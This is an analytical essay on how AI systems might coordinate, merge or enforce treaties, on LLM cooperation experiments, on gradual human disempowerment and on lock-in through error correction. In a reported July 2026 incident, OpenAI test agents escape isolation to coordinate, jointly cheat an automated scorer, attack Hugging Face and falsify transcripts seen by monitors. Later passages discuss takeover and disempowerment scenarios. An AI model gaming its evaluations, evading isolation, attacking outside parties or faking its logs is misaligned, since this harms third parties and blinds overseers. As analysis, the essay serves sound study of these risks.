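Two agents that could verify each other's code might go further and merge into one. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI, argued in 2019 that AI systems may be able to coordinate much more easily than humans, for example by combining their goals in a single agent. Two systems could design this agent together, hand over everything they own to it and then shut themselves down, so that neither could later break the agreement.

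The simplest joint goal is a weighted sum,

w·u_A + (1 − w)·u_B

where u_A and u_B measure how good the outcome is for each of the original agents. Suppose A owns 60 of 100 units of resources and wants observatories, while B owns 40 and wants gardens. They agree on w = 0.6. If each doubling of the resources spent on a goal adds the same amount of value, the merged agent will spend 60 units on observatories and 40 on gardens.

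But suppose that every extra observatory or garden is worth as much as the one before. A unit spent on observatories then always adds 0.6 to the total and a unit spent on gardens only 0.4, so the merged agent builds no gardens. B would be foolish to agree to this. It could ask instead for a fixed division of the resources, or for a lottery with a 40 per cent chance that everything goes to gardens. So agents that always value an extra unit as much as the last can still merge, but the weights alone won't make the deal fair.

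Disagreements about facts cause a different problem. Andrew Critch showed in 2017 that when two parties have different beliefs, the joint policy that both consider best gives more weight over time to the party whose predictions prove more accurate. Each expects its own predictions to be better, so both are willing to sign, but the merged agent's priorities can end up far from where they started.

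Each party must be able to check that the new agent has the agreed goal and that the other party has handed over everything. It is hard to prove that no copy, factory or weapon remains hidden. The parties could transfer their resources in steps of 1 per cent, so that neither risks much at once, but gradual transfers would not reveal a secret reserve. The party that knows more about designing minds might also build a bias into the new agent that the other cannot find.

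If two powers merge, there is one fewer independent power. If every power merged, the result would be a singleton, although the powers that formed it would have negotiated its goals.

### Treaties enforced by jointly designed AI

Powers that want to remain separate could instead build an enforcer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties with different values who can agree on a compromise could jointly design AI systems whose goal is that compromise, and give them enough military power to uphold it. They speculate that this could solve commitment problems, which can lead even well-informed states to war. They expect that reaching agreement would be a much bigger obstacle than paying for the system.

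A mediator in the prisoner's dilemma illustrates the principle on a small scale. Each player can let the mediator choose for them. If both accept, it cooperates for both. If only one accepts, it defects for that player, so the one who refused gets at most 1. Both accepting and getting 3 each is then an equilibrium. In *CoopEval* (2026), researchers tested six language models in four social dilemmas with four families of cooperation mechanisms, and included what they believe is the first implementation of mediation for such agents.

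A mediator needs no weapons because the players have let it make their moves, but sovereign states would have to hand over much more. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes a version in which two countries ensure that all their military and law-enforcement AIs and robots are loyal to a treaty between them. These machines would also prevent anyone from building disloyal ones. They would consult a treaty AI about unclear cases, and the parties could reload its original version to check later versions for changes. MacAskill thinks some of these treaties would probably appeal to both sides because they avoid the losses from war or economic conflict, although the treaties need not last for ever.

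To prevent a war, the treaty does not have to be perfectly reliable. In the earlier example of a declining power B, which has an even chance of winning now and a 40 per cent chance later, B attacks because war is worth 0.4 to it and waiting at most 0.37. Suppose that a treaty gives B 0.45 in every period, but that once A has grown stronger it holds only with probability v. If it fails, B gets 0.3. With δ at 0.9, waiting is worth

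0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × (0.45·v + 0.3·(1 − v)) = 0.315 + 0.135·v

B prefers to wait if v is at least 0.63. If A's later chance of winning were 90 per cent instead of 60, B would get nothing if the treaty failed, and v would have to be at least 0.88. The weaker side needs to be more confident that the treaty will work when a larger shift in power is coming.

That confidence is difficult to obtain. Inspectors under an ordinary arms-control treaty can count missiles, but here they would have to establish what each side's machines are trying to do, and that they have found all of them. MacAskill relies on future advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, and claims only that such verification would be possible in principle. Inspection could itself be dangerous, since anyone who understands how an army's AI systems make decisions also learns how to defeat them. The handover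 is another weak point, because one side's forces could already be loyal to the treaty while the other's still obey their government.

Such treaties would create a singleton if they covered every power and every important question. Parties to a treaty that covered only a few dangers could keep their independence in everything else.

### Conventions among language models

Nobody can yet test agents that merge or sign enforceable treaties, but researchers have tested groups of language models in simpler games. The simplest are pure coordination games, in which all players benefit from making the same choice, and it doesn't matter which.

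In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had each pick one of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points if its partner picked the same letter and lost 50 otherwise. Agents could see only their own last five interactions and weren't told that they belonged to a larger group. In most cases the whole population had adopted one letter by about the fifteenth round. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on two versions of Llama 3 reached agreement at similar speeds, while those based on the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

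Repeated interaction can give a group of AI agents a strong collective preference even when individual agents start without one, so a test of single agents would miss it. When agents based on Llama 3.1 had to coordinate on one of two letters, Q or M, they at first picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction they picked it 56 per cent of the time, because they did not respond symmetrically to mirror-image histories. After two failures to coordinate, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M with probability 0.85. After the same history with the letters reversed, it chose Q with probability only 0.45.

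Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. The share of committed agents needed to change the convention ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Experiments with humans had put the tipping point at about 25 per cent. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed agents. A convention's security therefore depends heavily on its content and on who follows it, and the fact that everyone follows it today is little evidence that it is secure.

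These agents lost nothing by switching letters. A convention about who may use which resources would leave some agents better off and others worse off, and those who benefited would defend it.

### When the agents have a reason to cheat

Vallinder and Hughes added a conflict of interest. Their 2024 experiment ran for ten generations, each with 12 agents that started with 10 units apiece and played 12 rounds. In every round, half of the agents could give part of their resources to a partner, who received twice the amount given. Agents never met the same partner twice, but they could see how their current partner had treated another agent, and how that other agent had behaved before. The six richest agents survived to the next generation, where six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own.

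The three models behaved very differently across five runs each. Average resources in groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents rose over the generations, those of GPT-4o agents fell slightly in every run, and several groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved before cooperation collapsed. Even Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of its resources in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern fits a game with several equilibria, where small initial differences determine which one the players reach.

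In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, giving donors the option to punish made Claude agents richer and Gemini agents much poorer. Donors could spend resources to destroy twice as much of a partner's. Claude agents did so in 0.06 per cent of encounters, and Gemini agents in 14 per cent.

This problem persists in newer models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) repeats several classic experiments, including one in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common fund. First-round contributions resembled those of humans in eight of eleven models, but later rounds differed. Human contributions usually decline over time and recover when members can pay to punish each other. The models' contributions did not decline, and the option to punish lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions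 fell most in the models that punished most. Punishment makes cooperation an equilibrium in the repeated game, but the theory assumes that those punished respond by behaving better.

Memory has mixed effects too. Vallinder and Hughes found that cooperation weakened or vanished when agents saw only a partner's last action and not the earlier links in the chain. *The Memory Curse* (2026), which tested small groups from seven openly available models in four repeated dilemmas, reports that longer recall weakens the intention to cooperate. The two findings need not conflict. Information about strangers helps an agent choose whom to trust, but a long record of its own dealings also preserves old grievances, and a strategy such as tit-for-tat needs only the previous round.

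It is also unclear how much of the rise in cooperation among Claude agents came from selection. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. If a model tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, cooperation will spread even when cooperators do no better than other agents.

An experiment published in October 2026 has the control needed to separate the two effects, although its agents solve arithmetic problems and do not cooperate. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a balance of 1,000 each and paid them 100 for every answer. One market fined them 500 for each wrong answer. Another charged them 1 for every token, or fragment of text, that they produced. Bankrupt agents made way for new ones, whose instructions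 were altered copies of a successful agent's. In a third version, agents earned and paid nothing, and the program replaced two of them at random in every round. The results after 25 rounds, averaged over ten runs, were:

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine for errors** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
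| **Charge for tokens** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **Random replacement** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The last row gives some support to the suspicion about biased copying. Accuracy rose even when success made no difference, although with ten runs the change was not statistically significant. The middle row is more worrying for agreements, because selection for brevity destroyed accuracy even though nobody penalised correct answers. Agents that wrote less also reasoned less. In eight of the ten runs in that market, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. The agents did not scheme, since they had no memory and no information about the payment rule.

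A disposition to keep agreements could disappear in the same way. If checking a treaty before acting makes careful agents slower, a market that rewards speed will select against them, even if every buyer would prefer honest agents at the same price.

### What a short run can reveal

Suppose that cooperation lasts through ten runs of 25 rounds each without collapsing. If it has a fixed probability h of collapsing in each round, the chance of seeing no collapse in those 250 rounds is (1 − h)²⁵⁰. This is below 5 per cent only if h is above about 1.2 per cent. The experiment therefore could not rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a value of 1 per cent, at which half of all such groups would collapse within 69 rounds. Showing with the same confidence that cooperation has at least an even chance of lasting a million rounds would take about 4.3 million rounds without a collapse.

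Some causes of collapse would rarely appear in a small experiment. A variant that occurs once in a million copies is unlikely to turn up in a group of 20. Even if it did, an advantage of one percentage point per round would increase its numbers relative to the others by only 28 per cent in 25 rounds, which would be hard to distinguish from luck. Over 1,000 rounds, the same advantage would multiply its relative numbers by about 21,000. The agents also cannot invent weapons, build new kinds of minds or rewrite the rules of the game.

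A further limitation is that all the agents in a group ran on the same model in the experiments on conventions, donations and arithmetic. Copies tend to interpret a situation in the same way, which may help them coordinate but may also make them fail together. Vallinder and Hughes expect mixed populations to be far more common in practice, but they leave these for future work, as do Ashery and colleagues. A famous game may also appear many times in a model's training data, and the model may simply repeat what people have written about it.

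Short experiments are much better at refuting claims of stability than at confirming them. A single collapse shows that cooperation does not always maintain itself, and a convention is fragile if one determined agent can disrupt it.

### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

The largest known case of coordination among AI agents occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some of them found a way to exchange messages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two employees and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face,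 a company that hosts AI models and data.

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to cheat the automated scorer. They shared what they learned and divided the work. One agent issued about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. The group also developed signals for claiming a job, objecting to a plan or telling others to stop. The signals did not always work, and coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

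Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others, which on its own looks like stronger cooperation than any of the laboratory games produced. However, recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and put considerable pressure on them, so the volunteers often had little to lose. The agents also had much the same aim, since a general way to cheat would have helped them all. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also called *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that one internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 per cent. The incident is therefore good evidence that similar agents with a shared aim can organise themselves quickly on a large scale, but we can learn little from it about rivals who must divide something between them.

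It also shows how cooperation among AI systems can be bad for everyone else. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. METR could not determine how much the collaboration achieved overall. The agents reached some milestones that none could have reached alone, but in the period under investigation they never found the general cheat they were looking for. The investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and these were often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from the data.

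The most important finding for treaties is that some agents learned to falsify their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. METR found false entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. All the false entries it saw were small tests, and it saw no agent succeed in rewriting the main record after the fact, but it could not rule out subtler changes. Military AI systems under a treaty might have far stronger reasons to deceive an inspector. Their logs would be good evidence only if the systems could not alter them, and the parties would have to establish this before either could safely disarm.

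## Whether humans could keep a secure place

AI systems that could hold each other to their promises might build a lasting order with no place for people. People are unlikely to secure a place in it by working, because AGI can do every job at least as well and as cheaply as they can. Some people expect customers will always want human priests and poets, but as Carlsmith noted in his 2025 talk, this assumes that humans will still have money to pay them. Keeping human labour important for ever would require severe restrictions on competition.

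Carlsmith uses the example of a security guard to separate labour from the values that direct it, and he separates both from the people or things those values are about. Today the three mostly go together, because people work to look after themselves and their families. He imagines a world after AGI in which everyone has an AI assistant that earns money, fights wars and brings them the proceeds. He finds the picture alien, but it makes sense of the idea that people could lose their jobs and still be in charge.

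People could also lose control and still live well. Machines, or the few people who commanded them, might provide generously for everyone else without letting them decide anything. Everyone else would then live comfortably only as long as those in control kept the values that made them generous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who remain numerous and prosperous but no longer influence civilisation's direction. It calls this permanent disempowerment only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence.

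### Why institutions serve people

Several of the workshop organisers have argued that people could lose their influence without any machine seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit attributes most of the effect to this dependence on people. The dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

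Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Companies make what customers can pay for, and most customers can pay because they work. If machines replace the workers, companies will cater to whoever has the money instead. In the milder version of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Under absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Food might then become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free.

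States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives governments a reason to educate their citizens. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated offices, factories and police would have less to fear or gain from its citizens. The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, which relies on income from oil or other resources and depends less on taxing its people. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the tokens AI systems produce, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has made many citizens comfortable without giving them much say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Norway's history fits the paper's advice to pass such taxes early, while governments still have a reason to care about their citizens.

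Culture has had a similar safeguard, because beliefs that ruined the people who held them tended to die out with them. If AI systems create and spread ideas, a harmful ideology can survive without healthy human followers. Even then, people might make more art than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more elaborate work and reach more people than before, but have little influence over the states around them.

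The change could begin before machines work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that humans will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient but the assistants distort what they produce, important work could drift away from human values while people still nominally do it.

One institution might correct another, for instance if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem to the state. Citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on it, giving it economic power over them just as it came to need them less.

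### Who would lose control

Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees that human wages will disappear but points out that people will still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, copying could drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax any surplus at more than 50 per cent. The owners' purchases would also determine which films and AI companions sold well.

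Davidson expects power to become concentrated in a few hands, but he doubts that those few would lose it too if engineers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend. The few dozen people running the leading states and companies could ask honest, superintelligent advisers whether they were about to lose control. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

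Kulveit replied that an institution's AI systems would probably serve the institution rather than the person at its head. British officials still collect taxes in the name of the king, though kings no longer have the large say they once had in how the money is spent. Another participant objected that the history of monarchy looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British kings gave way partly because they had learned from this.

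Another co-author of the paper suggested that leaders might knowingly give up control. A ruler could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI do as it pleased with his domain afterwards. Anyone who refused would have to compete with those who had accepted. Davidson granted that competition could push people into handing power to misaligned AI, but saw this mainly as a misalignment problem.

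They also disagree about culture. Kulveit thinks that culture largely produces people's wants, which economists take as given, so buyers cannot be relied on to keep culture healthy. Someone in the same discussion suggested that content favourable to humans might be about as engaging as the rest with only 1 per cent of the funding, because extra money would soon stop making content more attractive.

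Much of this dispute is therefore about whether the last few dozen powerful people would keep their power, since both sides predict much the same loss for everyone else. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A society in which most people were losing their income might stop building data centres. But an interruption would protect people permanently only if nobody resumed the work.

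### Shared law and the temptation to take

If people neither work nor govern, their security depends on property rights. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argued that people should care more about sharing a legal system with robots than about sharing values with them. Retired people today produce little and own a lot, but workers do not kill them for their savings. The courts that protect a pensioner's house also protect everyone else's. If robots relied on the same courts to keep peace among themselves, they would put their own property at risk by robbing humans.

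Suppose that humans own 30 per cent of all wealth, and that seizing it would make property so insecure that the other owners lost a tenth of theirs. The other owners would gain 30 per cent of all wealth and lose 7 per cent, so Hanson's protection would fail. If humans owned 1 per cent, the others would gain 1 per cent and lose almost 10 per cent. A small share is therefore safer than a large one, as long as robbing humans makes the other owners fear for their own property.

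Machines might be able to confiscate human property without undermining their own property rights. Henry VIII confiscated the land of the English monasteries in the 1530s, but the people who bought it kept their titles, and English property law survived. Owners who contribute nothing are tempting targets, and biological humans are unusually easy to distinguish from machines. If machines were confident that nobody would use the precedent against them, they might expect to lose only, say, a thousandth of their wealth by weakening property rights, so even a 1 per cent share held by humans would be worth taking.

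In the model of coalitions, the weakest power survived because the others could not trust each other after eliminating it. Verifiable agreements would remove this protection too, since machines could promise to eliminate no one after humans and prove that they would keep the promise. Hanson's argument is strongest if AI systems remain separate, suspicious of each other and dependent on ordinary courts. As they get better at making binding agreements among themselves, they have less need for a law that includes humans.

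### Legal rights for AI systems

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein want to give AI systems a stake in the law that protects people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that current law would put humans and a capable AI with different goals in a prisoner's dilemma. The AI's owners can switch it off or retrain it, and it has no lawful way to pursue its own goals, so each side may do best by disabling the other first. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, so that both sides could gain more from continued trade than from conflict.

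With the payoffs used earlier for the repeated dilemma, cooperation requires each player to give the next round at least 0.5 times the weight of the current one. If trade raises the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4, the threshold falls to 0.25. But this assumes that the victim survives a betrayal. An AI that could take everything at once would collect 5 in every later round, so trade worth 4 would not deter it.

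Trade can benefit both sides even if the machine is better at everything. Suppose a machine can make 100 parts or do 100 repairs in a day, and a person can make 1 part or do 5 repairs. If they trade one part for every two repairs, the person earns 2.5 parts a day instead of making 1, and the machine gives up 2.5 parts for five repairs instead of the 5 parts it could have made in the time the repairs would take. This is David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. However, the machine gains only 2.5 parts, or 2.5 per cent of a day's output. If the land and energy that keep the person alive are worth more to it than that, trade gives it no reason to leave those resources to the person.

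Legal rights would also let AI systems accumulate wealth. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents called the A-corp, responds to the objection that this would hasten human disempowerment by arguing that AI will become increasingly important to the economy anyway. A human owner would not naturally let an A-corp's assets serve the AI's private goals, but might choose to pay a successful AI a salary to spend on those goals. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to go further and let AI systems own capital, since a person can tell an AI to make as much money as possible and leave it unsupervised. A society that grants AI systems legal rights to prevent a conflict therefore takes on the slower risk that machines will save more than people do.

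### How saving changes who owns what

Suppose that people and machines earn the same return r on their wealth. Machines reinvest all of it, while people spend 1 per cent of their wealth each year. Human wealth H grows at r − 0.01 and machine wealth M at r, so

H/M = (H₀/M₀)·e^(−0.01·t)

The ratio halves every ln 2 ÷ 0.01, or about 69 years, whatever the return is. The return does determine whether people get richer or poorer. If they start with 99 per cent of everything, then:

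| Years | Human share of all wealth | Human wealth at a 2% return (start = 1) | Human wealth at a 0.5% return (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 97% | 2.7 | 0.61 |
| 460 | 50% | 99 | 0.10 |
| 920 | 1% | 9,900 | 0.01 |

Human wealth halves relative to machine wealth over 69 years, but at a 2 per cent return it also doubles in absolute terms, so people need not feel poorer. Once growth slows, as it must when physical resources run out, the same spending habits reduce the wealth people already have.

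The decline depends on people spending more as they get richer. If they spent a fixed amount each year, equal to 1 per cent of their original wealth, a 2 per cent return would soon make that amount trivial relative to their wealth. The ratio would fall by half and then stop. Humans could keep a large share for ever if they were satisfied with a fixed standard of living, though a growing population would raise total spending.

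Redistribution could also stop the decline, and would need only a small tax. If governments taxed machine wealth at an annual rate τ and gave people the proceeds, the human share would settle at τ ÷ 0.01, so a tax of 0.1 per cent would hold it at 10 per cent. It would be difficult to maintain a government that will collect the tax for centuries when the owners paying it control nine-tenths of the economy.

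### The patient inherit

Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that the most patient people would end up with all the capital, and Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In Becker's model, returns fall as capital accumulates, until only the most patient household still finds it worthwhile to hold any. The others live on their wages, which full automation might eliminate.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought this reasoning to a wider audience in December 2025 with *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They revisit Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers to use it. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages. This correction would disappear if robots could do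 the work themselves.

Wealth is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes score 0.42, wealth 0.75 and shares in public companies probably over 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that AI would freeze such a distribution, because everyone would have equally good investment advice and earn the same return. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might then settle at about 0.95. The highest level recorded so far is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect inequality to keep rising, though, because some people will save more and the rich will have access to better investments. Most people cannot invest in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen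 from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now.

Attitudes to risk also matter. Imagine an investment that each round is equally likely to triple the money put into it or lose it all. Someone who stakes everything each time is soon ruined. Staking half of one's wealth brings no growth in the long run, while staking a quarter brings about 6 per cent a round. A quarter is the stake given by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel conclude that the earth will end up belonging to those who start rich, save most, invest roughly in this way and can bind themselves and their heirs to continue. An AI that does not age and has no children could meet the last three conditions better than any family. A trust managed by such an AI under a dead founder's instructions could too, though humans would own its wealth only nominally.

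A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in the comments that AI systems, not the heirs of today's rich, would own nearly everything. He drew on an essay by Millidge. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that humanity will not by default survive as a class living off what it owns. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy had the land and the political connections, but much of the new wealth went to manufacturers. A rapid transition creates new kinds of capital, and AI systems would be the first to know which ones to buy. Davidson answers that people can have AI systems invest for them. They could then avoid the aristocrats' mistake, unless the AI advisers are disloyal or the law keeps ordinary investors out of the best companies.

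Trammell and Patel see a steep global tax on capital as essentially the only way to limit inequality. The tax would no longer have to preserve the rewards for hard work, but investors could move their capital abroad faster. If an investor with equal holdings in two countries puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes, the holdings there will be twice as large as those in the other country after about eight years at a 5 per cent return, and within a year at 100 per cent. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) adds that the debate conflates several separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers and who actually pays a tax.

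Trammell and Patel think citizens could keep enough power to demand such a tax. People can have power because production depends on them or because they can destroy things, and Trammell and Patel suggest that the ability to destroy might remain widespread. The objector replied that engineered diseases threaten humans far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would also have a reason to keep fewer people, or to confine them. His reply seems right about a fully automated state, so the tax would depend on institutions that people set up before they lose their bargaining power.

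One reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compared AI systems to children, whose parents expect them to take over. On that view, the reader found a peaceful decline in the human share much less troubling.

### Living at different speeds

These calculations use human years, but machines may experience far more history in the same time. Davidson supposes that superintelligent AI systems will think more than 100 times as fast as people. At exactly 100 times, an 80-year human life would span 8,000 years of machine experience, which is longer than written history. The four years between elections would be 400 years for the machine officials whom voters were supposed to supervise. The ems in Hanson's book typically run about 1,000 times as fast as humans, so a human lifetime would span 80,000 years of their experience.

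Suppose a legal order protecting human property has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in each year that machines experience. That is very stable by human standards. But machines running at 100 times human speed would experience 8,000 years during an 80-year human life, and the order's chance of lasting that long is 0.999^8000, or about one in 3,000. For it to have a 90 per cent chance, the risk in each machine year would have to be below about one in 76,000.

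History might not speed up as much as thought does. Factories take time to build, and ships take time to cross an ocean. Human institutions change partly because each generation dies and the next wants something else. That would not happen among minds that did not age. If laws change at the pace of construction or of new generations, a person who lives 80 years might see no more upheaval than they would today.

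The 69-year halving depends only on what share of their wealth people spend in a calendar year, so speed does not affect it. But speed does make slow decisions more damaging. If the economy doubled every month, someone who left money idle for a month while deciding where to invest it would lose half her share of total wealth. She also could not closely supervise an assistant that ran day and night at 100 times her speed. If she spent an hour a day checking its work, it would do 2,400 hours of thinking in the same day. She would have to let it act for her, and it would have to keep her values through thousands of years of its own experience.

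## How an institution could preserve its goals

The founders of a government or a trust may want it to pursue the same goal for a million years. An AI assistant that has to keep one person's values for thousands of years of its own experience faces a smaller version of this problem. Human institutions seldom keep the same goal for even a few centuries, because founders die, successors want other things, and people disagree about what the founding documents mean. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove all these causes of change. They ask whether an institution's goals could stay the same once it had power, and leave aside how it would gain that power.

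### Minds in place of texts

A constitution can come to require something different even if its wording never changes. The American ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" has the same wording as in 1791, when federal law allowed courts to hang people for forging government securities. Judges can only guess what the people who wrote the ban would have thought of a punishment that did not exist then.

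The first step in *AGI and Lock-in* is therefore to store minds as well as texts. The founders could leave behind emulations of their own brains, or an AI system that judges new cases as they would have. Future officials could consult these minds about situations that the texts didn't cover. The answers might be unwise, but a mind that always started from the same stored state and received the same information would give the same answer after a million years as on the first day. The institution's goal could even be as loose as "do what these people would have wanted".

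### Copying without errors

A digital mind is a long string of bits, and bits sometimes flip. Suppose that an archive holds several copies of a file, that each copy fails independently with probability 1 per cent in any period, and that the archive then repairs every copy to match the majority. It loses the original only if most copies fail in the same period. With three copies, the probability of this is

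3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03 per cent. More copies reduce it quickly:

| Copies | Chance of losing the original in one period | Average time until loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 periods |
| 3 | 0.03% | About 3,400 periods |
| 5 | 0.001% | About 100,000 periods |
| 7 | 0.00003% | About 2.9 million periods |

The repairs matter as much as the copies. Without repairs, half of the copies would be bad after 69 periods, and the majority would be right only half the time.

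Every two extra copies cut the risk by a factor of nearly 30, so preserving the archive for much longer takes only a few more copies. To keep the total risk below 0.1 per cent, the archive needs 11 copies for a million periods, 15 for a billion and 19 for a trillion.

The computer running a mind can also make mistakes at any step. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts by a similar method. To complete a computation of w steps safely, each step must fail with a probability well below 1/w. As long as the parts are not too unreliable to begin with, adding copies reduces that probability exponentially, so the extra hardware grows only in proportion to log(w). Going from a billion steps to a billion billion therefore only doubles the extra hardware.

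When the paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell asked how much extra storage a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would need for the chance of any error in a billion years to fall below 1 per cent. Finnveden started from a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, which gives a bit stored once a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. If the computer stored three copies of each bit and took a majority vote every day, any particular bit would almost certainly last, but about a million of the petabyte's bits would still go wrong. With five copies of each bit, the whole petabyte would have a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving intact.

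Fires and earthquakes destroy whole machines, so he added five separate sites. If each site had a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster on any day and its owners replaced it within a day, there would be a 99.96 per cent chance that at least one was working at all times for a billion years. Together the two precautions require 25 times the original storage. They also require a functioning civilisation to supply electricity and replace old hardware, because an unattended hard drive would lose its magnetism long before a billion years had passed.

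Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that gave up 96 per cent of its storage would fall behind its competitors, or whether even a singleton might accept some risk of value drift to get ten times the capacity. Finnveden agreed that protecting every bit in this way would be a serious handicap, but thought that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would take few resources. Stability could also be an advantage, because random errors might split a society into factions that a united enemy could easily conquer. In that case, even a power that did not care about value drift would want to prevent such errors.

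### Errors that copies share

These figures all depend on copies failing independently. Suppose instead that one failure in 100 has a cause that affects every copy at once, such as a faulty update that the archive installs everywhere. The chance of losing the original is then at least 0.01 per cent per period, whether the archive has 5 copies or 19, and there would be about 100 such losses on average over a million periods. To have a 99 per cent chance of lasting that long, the archive would need a shared-failure risk below about one in 100 million per period.

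The calculation for the five sites has the same weakness, because it multiplies five probabilities of 0.001 as if the sites would fail independently. That is reasonable for local earthquakes, but a world war could destroy all five copies, and an official with enough authority could delete them. Spreading copies across the Earth and later across other planets would leave only worldwide catastrophes and deliberate action as threats, which is all that Finnveden and colleagues claim for it. The calculation therefore gives good reason to think that accidental corruption need not end an institution, but it does little to rule out a mistake that the institution makes everywhere at once.

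Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, accepts the claim about error correction and regards it as a danger. Even the North Korean regime changed somewhat with each new leader, but a digital ruler would not have to change. The group suggests adding random noise to the ruling system's internal numbers, forcing it to restart regularly, or designing it to stop working after a time. Noise would make the system worse at its tasks. The group also concedes that some of its proposals would fail against a superintelligence. Any such measure would have to be in place before the ruler took power, since a ruler that wanted to last would remove it.

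### Drift through learning

Error correction restores a file to its earlier state, but it cannot do this for a mind that is supposed to learn, because learning requires the mind to change.

This would not matter if engineers could keep an AI's goals in a separate file that learning never changed. Jim Buhler, another reader on the forum, remarked that such a system's values would be locked in by default. Finnveden agreed that one could preserve them just by storing the file with enough redundancy. But humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AGI turns out similar, new experiences might occasionally shift its values. The authors say it is hard to be confident otherwise.

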